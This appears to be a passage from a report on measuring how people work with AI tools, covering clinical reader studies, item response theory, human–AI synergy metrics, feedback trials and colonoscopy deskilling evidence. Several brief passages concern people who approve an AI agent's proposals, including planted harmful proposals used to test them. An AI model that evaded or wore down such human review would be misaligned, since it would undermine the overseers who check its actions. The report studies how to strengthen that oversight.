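
The AI agent alone passed 0.67% of its tasks, or 2.89% when a researcher stepped in to fix purely procedural failures. The team did much better than either the person or the agent alone, which is synergy in the strict sense, but the selection of tasks guaranteed that the agent would score close to zero. Only the team's 12-point gain over the person is informative, and even this comes from tasks meant to be slow to do by hand, with a one-hour limit.

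Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. They tested the models Copilot offered in July 2025, and a newer agent may solve some of the tasks alone. They also advise extreme caution about using the benchmark in recruitment or performance reviews. With two tasks in each condition, one person's pass rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to judge an individual.

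### Seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical datasets collected by sequential reading. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and the spinal and colorectal studies used a real one. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Assisted | Switched when wrong and AI right | Held firm when right and AI wrong |
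|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

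Only the last three showed synergy. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if people always keep an answer on which they and the AI agree, synergy requires operators to be right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer against the AI's advice (human correction) and when they switch to the AI's answer (algorithmic correction). In the knee study, radiologists kept 202 right answers against wrong advice and 238 wrong answers against right advice, so human correction failed and their final score was below the AI's.

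This is a helpful way to tally the results, but it doesn't explain much. With agreement, the team's lead over the AI equals the first count minus the second, divided by the number of decisions. A study without synergy therefore fails one of the two conditions by definition.

Campagner and colleagues' counts show that, in the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept 85 to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong but took good advice only 16 to 41% of the time. This is evidence against the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. In the two studies with a real AI, clinicians took good advice 77 to 81% of the time. People may discount advice in an experiment with an invented AI, but two studies with real tools are too few to be sure.

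The counts also show how large the second-look effect can be. Campagner and colleagues treat every decision as yes or no, so if the AI gives the same wrong answer as a clinician, its advice can't have led her to the right one. In the colitis study, clinicians corrected 52 wrong answers that the AI shared and abandoned 15 right answers that it shared, a net gain of 37 correct decisions. The overall gain was 70, so more than half of it could have come from looking again.

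### Item response theory

When operators see different cases with and without a tool, their scores mix skill with the difficulty of the cases. Item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests, estimates the two separately. In its simplest form, each person has an ability, θ, and each question or case has a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

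P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where e is about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If her ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, her chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. At one unit below, it is 27%.

The analyst can't observe a person's ability, θ, so the estimate is the value that makes the person's answers most probable. Suppose someone judges cases of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, and gets the first two right and the last one wrong. The probability of that pattern is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27 if her ability is 0, 0.32 if it is 1, and 0.23 if it is 2. The probability is highest at an ability of about 0.8, so that is the estimate. The analyst estimates the difficulties from everyone's answers at the same time, which works only if the groups share some cases or some people.

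This simple model allows a fair comparison of operators who judged different sets of cases. An operator who gets 60% right on cases of difficulty 1 has an estimated ability of 1.4. A colleague who gets 80% right on cases of difficulty −0.5 has an estimated ability of 0.9, so the first operator is more able despite the lower score. When everyone judges the same cases, as in PERFORMS, raw scores rank operators in the same order as the model, so there is less need for it.

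Analysts can add further terms. Casabianca (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, uses models that separate the quality of an output from the behaviour of the person who rates it, so that a strict scorer doesn't lower the result. To study work with a tool, one can give each person a second ability, κ, that replaces θ whenever she has the tool:

- without the tool, the chance depends on θ − b;
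- with the tool, it depends on κ − b.

If everyone's ability with the tool (κ) equaled their ability without it (θ) plus the same amount, the tool would help everyone equally and there would be no separate skill in using it. People whose κ is higher than their θ would predict are better at working with the tool than at the task itself.

Even so, κ depends on the tool as well as the person. When the tool improves, κ rises for everyone, since the difficulty of the cases stays the same. An analyst with data on only one tool can compare its users with one another but cannot tell how much of anyone's κ would remain with a different tool.

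### The model of Riedl and Weidmann

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied a Bayesian version of item response theory to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a chatbot. The model estimates each person's ability alone and their ability with the chatbot, and tracks how their behaviour fluctuates from moment to moment. It starts from an assumption about how abilities are spread across people, so it pulls estimates based on little data toward the average.

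People's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 23 points with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are measured against the person working alone. Strict synergy would be measured against the person or the model alone, whichever scores higher. The gains differ by only 6 points, which shows why a model's own score is a poor guide to its value for users. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested this in *ChatBench* with 396 questions and two language models, and found that the models' accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose keeping standalone tests for cheap screening and running tests with real participants before a system is deployed.

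Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people's ability when working alone is distinct from their ability when working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports the evidence. A statistical model with two abilities predicted answers better than a model with one, by 50.9 on a scale of predictive accuracy (standard error 10.2). This is strong evidence that the two abilities differ, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. With enough data, even two abilities with a correlation of 0.95 would count as distinct.

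The study links skill with AI to theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others know and think. People with more of this ability did better with a chatbot but not when working alone. The researchers suggest that such people judge more accurately what the AI knows and phrase their messages accordingly. General diligence is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have helped people working alone. But the study did not randomly assign perspective-taking, and a talent for written conversation could explain both it and the better results. Riedl and Rosas add that AI gave no benefit to people with none of this ability, but their estimate of −0.07 has an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is consistent with anything from clear harm to clear benefit.

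Riedl and Weidmann found that weaker solvers gained the most from AI, though strong ones still performed best. In Yu's study, weak radiologists did not consistently gain more. These results may differ partly because of the scale used to measure gains. Adding 1.4 units of ability raises one person's accuracy from 50% to 80% but another's from 90% to 97%, so the same gain in ability is worth 30 percentage points to the first person and 7 to the second. A report that says who gained most should therefore give the gain in both ability units and percentage points.

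### Copying a strong tool

A person who copies a 90% accurate tool scores higher than Operator A, so assisted accuracy can reward someone who contributes nothing. Riedl and Rosas argue that copying can't explain the gains with chatbots, because people improved by 0.80 on the model's scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01) even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. People who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more on questions the AI could solve (correlation 0.80).

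The reply is good but not conclusive, because a language model's answers vary. If a chatbot answers a question correctly one time in five, researchers may class it as unable to solve the question, yet some users will still get the right answer from it. Another attempt at the question might also help, as it seems to have done in the colitis study.

To identify copying, an organisation should show each operator's score beside the score they would get by accepting all the advice, and report success separately for cases where the advice was wrong. An operator who always copies a tool that is right 90% of the time would score 90% overall, the same as the tool, and zero on the wrong-advice cases.

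### Synergy as information

Riedl and Rosas want to settle arguments about the word "synergy" by defining it mathematically. Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the information two sources provide about an outcome into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and synergy, which is available only when the two are combined.

Suppose a payment is suspicious exactly when the card and the delivery address belong to different countries, and each is equally likely to be French or Belgian. The operator knows only the card's country and the tool only the address's. Neither fact alone changes the odds that the payment is suspicious, but together they determine whether it is, so all of the information is synergistic.

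In real data, it is hard to separate what only the AI reveals, what only the person reveals, what both reveal, and what only their combination reveals. Riedl and Rosas therefore look for conditions in which the first three are near zero. On questions that the AI can't solve and people find hard, neither reveals much alone and there can be almost nothing that both reveal, so any improvement must come from the combination. The two also report that people changed a wrong solo answer to a right joint one on 31 to 38% of the hardest questions and 17 to 19% of the easiest. If those are shares of all answers, part of the difference arises because people have more wrong answers to change on hard questions.

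A manager can't use this definition to judge whether the pair does better than the tool alone, because a pair can have synergistic information and still do worse. The definition also counts knowledge that the person already had but recalled only because of the conversation. Riedl and Rosas openly accept this, since the knowledge had no effect until the person and the tool worked together. It matters to an employer whether a printed checklist would have reminded the person just as well, and a study could test this by giving another group the checklist instead of the chatbot.

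### A trait, or knowledge of one version?

Someone who does well with a particular chatbot may have a general talent for working with AI, or may have learned how that chatbot behaves. The correlation of 0.80 between the two kinds of question suggests that the skill is general within one tool, but doesn't show whether it carries over to other tools. Riedl and Rosas note that with a single AI partner, one can't separate a person's own skill from how well the person and the tool suit each other.

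Only a crossed design, in which the same operators use more than one tool, can show whether skill with one tool carries over to another. Suppose operators' skill with one tool has a correlation of 0.5 with their skill with another, after adjusting for unaided skill. Someone who scores 6 points above her colleagues with the current tool would then be expected to score about 3 points above them with its replacement. An employer could reasonably use such a figure to choose people for training, but not to certify them for tools they haven't used. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation over several generations of tools, so it would be rash to treat skill with AI as a fixed trait.

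Organisations seldom have more than a few tools to cross with their operators, which creates a statistical difficulty as well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, 2026) warns that item response models can distort claims about AI systems when the set of systems is small or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. With three tools, it's safer to report each tool's results separately than to estimate a distribution of tools.

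### When the tool is updated

Success rates, like override rates, could lead a manager to mistake a change of tool for complacency. If the operator in the opening table who ignores the advice moved from the 75% tool to the 90% tool, her success rate when the advice is wrong would fall from 72% to 30%, although she hadn't changed.

It is just as easy to mistake a better tool for a better operator. If the accuracy of Operator A's tool improved from 90% to 95% and her success rates did carry over, her own accuracy would rise from 88.5% to 91.75%. If she had taken a training course that month, an evaluator would wrongly credit the course for the gain.

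In item response theory, a case with new advice is a new item with its own difficulty. Cases whose advice stayed the same can serve as anchors that link the old scale to the new one. Their difficulty may also change if the update makes people trust the tool more, so it helps to add a bridging study. In this study, a sample of operators judges saved advice from both versions, in random order, within the same few weeks. Suppose this group averages 82% with the old version and 86% with the new one. An operator who went from 84% before the update to 87% after it gained 3 points, less than the 4 points the update alone would give her. She was 2 points above the group and is now 1 point above it, a change that could easily be due to chance.

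Chatbots make this harder because each conversation is different and there is no fixed advice to save. The organisation can at least have all operators use the same version during a test and record the version and date beside each score. It should also give each score an expiry date, because the score measures skill with a version that may be withdrawn.

### When nobody can work unaided

Some operators, such as people who approve an AI agent's actions, have no unaided performance to measure, and a newly trained radiologist may never have worked without software. How much the tool improves their decisions is then unknown, but other comparisons are still possible.

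For the approver, two fixed policies can serve as the missing baseline. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them harmful, and the organisation judges one harmful action to be as bad as 50 needless refusals. With one penalty point per needless refusal, approving everything scores 500 and refusing everything scores 990. An approver who stops seven harmful proposals and refuses 60 harmless ones scores 3 × 50 + 60 = 210. She does much better than either policy, so her review is worth having. The comparison doesn't show how much of her success comes from the agent's explanations, but the organisation could test that by varying the explanations at random.

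Comparing the radiologist's score when she uses the software with the software's score alone tests half of the definition of synergy. If hers is no higher, there is no synergy, however well she would have done without the software. If hers is higher, she is contributing something, at least on those cases. Operators can still be ranked against one another if they all receive the same saved advice. For tasks that neither a person nor an AI can attempt alone, Riedl and Rosas recommend assigning people to teams at random, ideally several times, and measuring their skills on other tasks.

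Where people can still work unaided, it is worth testing them that way occasionally, both in case the software fails and to help interpret the gain from using it. If a radiologist's unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 70% while her assisted accuracy stayed at 85%, the gain would rise from 5 points to 15. An organisation that tracked only the gain would count her loss of skill as a benefit of the software.

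## Does feedback improve operators, and does the tool erode their skill?

An organisation that has scored its operators will want to show them the results to help them improve. If their next scores are higher, the feedback may have helped, or the scores may have risen by chance. Repeated testing can also reveal that operators are getting worse at work they once did without the tool.

### What feedback can change

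Feedback can improve an operator's discrimination, her ability to tell wrong advice from right. It can instead shift her criterion, so that she objects more readily without recognising errors any better, or make her conform, so that she gives her colleagues' answers whether or not they are right. The table shows an invented operator who judges 200 yes-or-no cases, 40 of them with wrong advice. In 30 of the 200 cases, most of her colleagues are wrong.

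| | Before feedback | Better discrimination | Shifted criterion | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | 20 | 24 | 28 | 20 |
| Right advice rejected (of 160) | 16 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% | 76% | 82% |
| Agreement with most colleagues | 85% | 85% | 79% | 94% |
| Right when most colleagues are wrong (of 30) | 12 | 17 | 12 | 3 |

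The shift in criterion lowers her accuracy but may still be worthwhile, because she catches 8 more errors while making 20 more needless objections.

Conformity is visible only in the last two rows. It would raise accuracy in a group whose majority is nearly always right, but the group would lose a person who used to notice some of the majority's mistakes.

To tell the effects apart, an organisation needs reference answers, enough wrong-advice cases to calculate d′ and c, each operator's answer to every case, and new cases for the second test.

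### Why outliers drift back

Suppose that, of 100 operators, half get 80% of cases right on average and half get 90%, and that on each test luck adds or subtracts 5 points with equal probability. On the first test, 25 operators score 75%, 50 score 85% and 25 score 95%. Everyone who scored 75% is an operator who averages 80% and had bad luck, so that group will average 80% on the next test. The group that scored 95% will average 90%. The lowest scorers gain 5 points and the highest lose 5, although nobody's skill has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

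A manager who sends the 25 lowest scorers on a course will therefore see a 5-point gain even if the course has no effect. She could instead send half of them, chosen at random, and compare them with the other half. If the trained operators then average 83% and the others 80%, the course accounts for 3 points of the trained group's 8-point gain.

### Evidence from breast screening

The organisers of PERFORMS introduced their optional set of mostly normal and benign cases because false recalls were increasing. Chen, James and colleagues reported the results in a 2023 conference abstract. Of the 409 readers who took the set, 317 also took the regular sets before and after. Their recall rate fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of healthy women they correctly returned to routine screening rose from 83.3% to 88.0%.

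These numbers don't establish the abstract's conclusion that targeted training can change a reader's performance. The two regular sets contained images of different women. If about 40 of the 60 women in each set were free of cancer, a rise of 4.7 points amounts to about two cases, so two normal images in the first set that were unusually easy to mistake for cancer could have produced it. Having 317 readers doesn't rule this out, because they all saw the same images. Scores on the same two regular sets from readers who skipped the optional set would show how much of the change came from the images, but the abstract doesn't give them.

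It doesn't report how many cancers the readers found either. Under the same assumption about the mix, the published rates imply that they found about 78% of cancers before and 80% after, so they don't seem to have avoided false recalls by missing more cancers.

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* compares 41 Australian readers' real detection rates in the two years before and the two years after the year of their first test. The median rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, an increase just short of statistical significance. The 28 readers who improved rose from 52.7 to 62.4, and the 13 who got worse fell from 61.8 to 54.8. The researchers suggest that readers who start with low detection rates have more room to improve.

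Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A typical reader in the study saw 3,784 women a year, which means about 42 cancers in two years. The change in a reader's rate between two such periods has a standard error of about 12 per 10,000 women. If nobody's skill had changed, about half the readers' rates would have risen and half would have fallen, typically by about 8 per 10,000, and the rates that rose would have started lower.

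Readers whose detection rose may have shifted their criterion. They had higher sensitivity on the test than the others (a median of 92.5%, compared with 85%) but lower specificity (66.5%, compared with 83%), and AUC had almost no correlation with the change in detection, so the improvers flagged images more readily. However, the same group's earlier work found that recall rates fell after readers took test sets, which a greater readiness to flag would not cause.

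### Feedback in the laboratory

Most laboratory studies of people working with AI give participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

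They measured strict synergy, in standard deviations.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The analysis gives an 84% probability that synergy was higher with feedback, and 97% among studies with explanations. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reason is that explanations give people something to learn from, but only if they find out which ones came with wrong answers.

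None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or AI systems whose errors were easier to recognise. The result for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 measurements. Adding other study features to the analysis one at a time did not reverse the effects, but unrecorded features could still explain them. The three studies with data on every case found that, when the task offered useful clues, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. They could equally have become more willing to follow the AI in general (a shift in criterion) or better at telling when it was right (an improvement in discrimination).

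Feedback in these experiments is also immediate and correct. Feedback in routine work rarely is, so an organisation that wants the same conditions has to create them with stored cases.

### Training people to use advice

Neither the Pakistani trial nor the 2025 trial with deliberately wrong recommendations can show whether training helped, because neither had an untrained group. Trained physicians in the 2025 trial were still susceptible to wrong advice, though they might have done even worse without training.

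A trial of training could randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then assign each to receive sound or flawed advice. If training helps physicians tell the two apart, it should reduce the harm from flawed advice without reducing the benefit from sound advice. If it only makes them suspicious, it will reduce both.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. A general lecture on automation bias may therefore help operators less than practice on the mistakes a particular tool makes.

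### Which designs support a causal claim

Randomly assigning operators to get feedback or not is the clearest way to show that feedback caused an improvement. If managers want everyone to get it, they can draw lots for who starts first and compare the early starters with those still waiting. They can also give half the operators feedback on missed cancers and the other half feedback on false alarms, and compare the two halves. A crossover, in which each operator spends one period with feedback and one without, is a poor choice because people can't unlearn what the feedback taught them when they switch.

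Even a randomized trial needs many operators. If each test includes 40 cases where the tool's advice is wrong, chance alone moves an operator's success rate on those cases by about 11 percentage points from one test to the next. A trial needs about 20 operators per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and nearly 80 per group for a 5-point effect, so most hospitals would have to pool their results.

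Comparing low scorers before and after feedback is the weakest design, because their scores would tend to rise anyway through regression to the mean. Comparing volunteers who receive feedback with non-volunteers helps, but the volunteers may be keener to improve.

### A feedback cycle

A radiology department could run its cycle twice a year as follows. The intervals are illustrative.

1. As soon as a radiologist finishes the set, she sees her success rates on missed cancers, false alarms and right advice, each with its margin of error. Beside them is the score she would have got by accepting everything.
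2. She goes through each case she got wrong, with the image, the saved advice, her answer, and the reference answer with the reason for it.
3. When everyone has finished, the group discusses about ten cases, chosen because most people got them wrong or opinion was split. Somebody who rejected wrong advice explains what she saw. If the group shows that a reference answer is mistaken, the organisers correct it and rescore everyone.
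4. A radiologist whose score is suspiciously low takes a second test on new cases within a month.
5. If that score is low too, she gets training. If it is also below a fixed minimum, a colleague checks her decisions before they take effect until she passes.

Training should depend on the operator's problem. An operator with a low d′ needs practice on many examples of the errors they miss. For an operator with a normal d′ who objects far more or less often than the consequences of each kind of error justify, a conversation about those consequences may be enough. An operator who does well with the tool but badly without it needs time with it switched off.

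Before switching to a software update, the department should run the new version on archived cases. If this reveals a new kind of error, radiologists should see examples before the switch and take a short test about a month later, once they are used to the new version. If the advice has hardly changed, they can wait for the next regular round.

People who approve an AI agent's actions can get feedback much sooner, because the system can show them within seconds that a proposal was planted and why it was harmful. Baggage-screening software gives similar feedback on fictional weapons.

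### When scores rank or punish

Ranking operators means treating small differences in their scores as real. In the earlier example of forty operators scored on 60 cases, only 30% of the variation came from true differences between operators, and the rest was luck. If managers dismissed the lowest-scoring tenth, roughly one in eight of those dismissed would be better than the average operator.

Punishment also changes how people take the test and do the work. If managers penalise only missed cancers, a radiologist can protect herself by recalling nearly everyone. If they penalise overrides that turn out to be wrong, she can accept all the tool's advice. Some Polish employment advisers had reason to do the same when their managers feared scrutiny. Operators may also ask colleagues for the answers or refuse to let anyone compare their scores with their routine work. The organisation then loses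 the information that would show who needs help.

But an organisation can't promise that scores will never have consequences, because a radiologist who misses most cancers shouldn't be reading scans alone. It can limit the damage by showing detailed results only to the operator and her trainer. Managers would learn only whether she has met the fixed minimum, and would act only after a second test.

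### The Polish colonoscopy study

Measuring operators' unaided skill requires a separate test with the tool switched off. The best-known evidence that this skill can decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates have fewer cancers later.

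Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after that point. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

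Other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

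The examinations with AI are a reason to take these alternatives seriously. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived, although the adjusted difference could be chance. If the second period's patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that exposure to AI lowers unaided detection, which would make the software look more useful in randomised trials than it is.

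The five female doctors account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean. That may explain the differences between centres, but it explains the overall fall less well, because nobody chose the four centres for their high rates.

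It also seems unlikely that three months erased skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. A reminder may be enough if doctors have lost attention, but if they have lost skill, they need practice. Testing them on recorded examinations, with their knowledge, could help distinguish the two, since inattentive doctors would probably do well and doctors who had lost the skill would not.

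### Replies and later studies

The researchers told The Hospitalist that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their December 2025 reply to letters in the journal, where they called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed better studies to find out whether the effect was genuine.

One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposes "skill reallocation" in place of deskilling. Doctors who leave some of the spotting to software may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. It recommends auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The study doesn't show that this reallocation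 took place.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.)

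| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with AI was statistically significant, and it did not clearly persist. Their third phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the change after AI runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which is consistent with some loss, but a smaller one than the Polish study's main estimate.

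Mori is an author of both studies. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once people stop using the software. The results fit that idea, but the studies used different software and measured different things. AI also did not help the experienced Norwegians, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill.

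*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors, again without random assignment. In examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Beginners could even gain from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reports such a gain in trainees' later examinations, but it covers only six doctors.

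A hospital can't rely on routine figures to tell whether one of its doctors is losing skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 of her unaided examinations from before the software arrived and another 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 in each period. Testing her on recorded cases with known answers would give a usable score much sooner.

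### If the tool is always available

Some people see no reason to preserve skills that software has made unnecessary. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) sums up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". There is good evidence that AI can increase cancer detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, in which reading with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

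The risk of software breaking down is a weak reason to worry about lost skill. Suppose software raises a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 34%, while her unaided rate falls to 22%. If the software is unavailable for 10 in every 1,000 examinations, she detects a problem in about 59 more patients during the other 990 and misses fewer than one more during those 10.

The stronger reply is that the software makes mistakes even while it is running. A doctor can find a growth that it failed to mark only by searching the whole picture herself, as she does without AI. In another of the December letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on. They worry that doctors will look for the markings and stop looking for growths. The same expert at the Science Media Centre warns that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes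 on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

How much unaided skill matters therefore depends on whether it helps people catch the tool's errors. An organisation can check this by comparing operators' unaided scores with how often they catch the tool's wrong advice. If the better unaided operators catch more errors, letting the skill fade makes assisted work less safe. If nobody catches any, the skill may be dispensable, but the organisation also has no basis for claiming that a person is checking the tool.

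People who approve an agent's actions can lose skill too. A systems administrator who once wrote commands herself may forget what they do after a year of approving the agent's. Her employer can test this by hiding the agent's explanation and asking her what a command would change and whether she could undo it.
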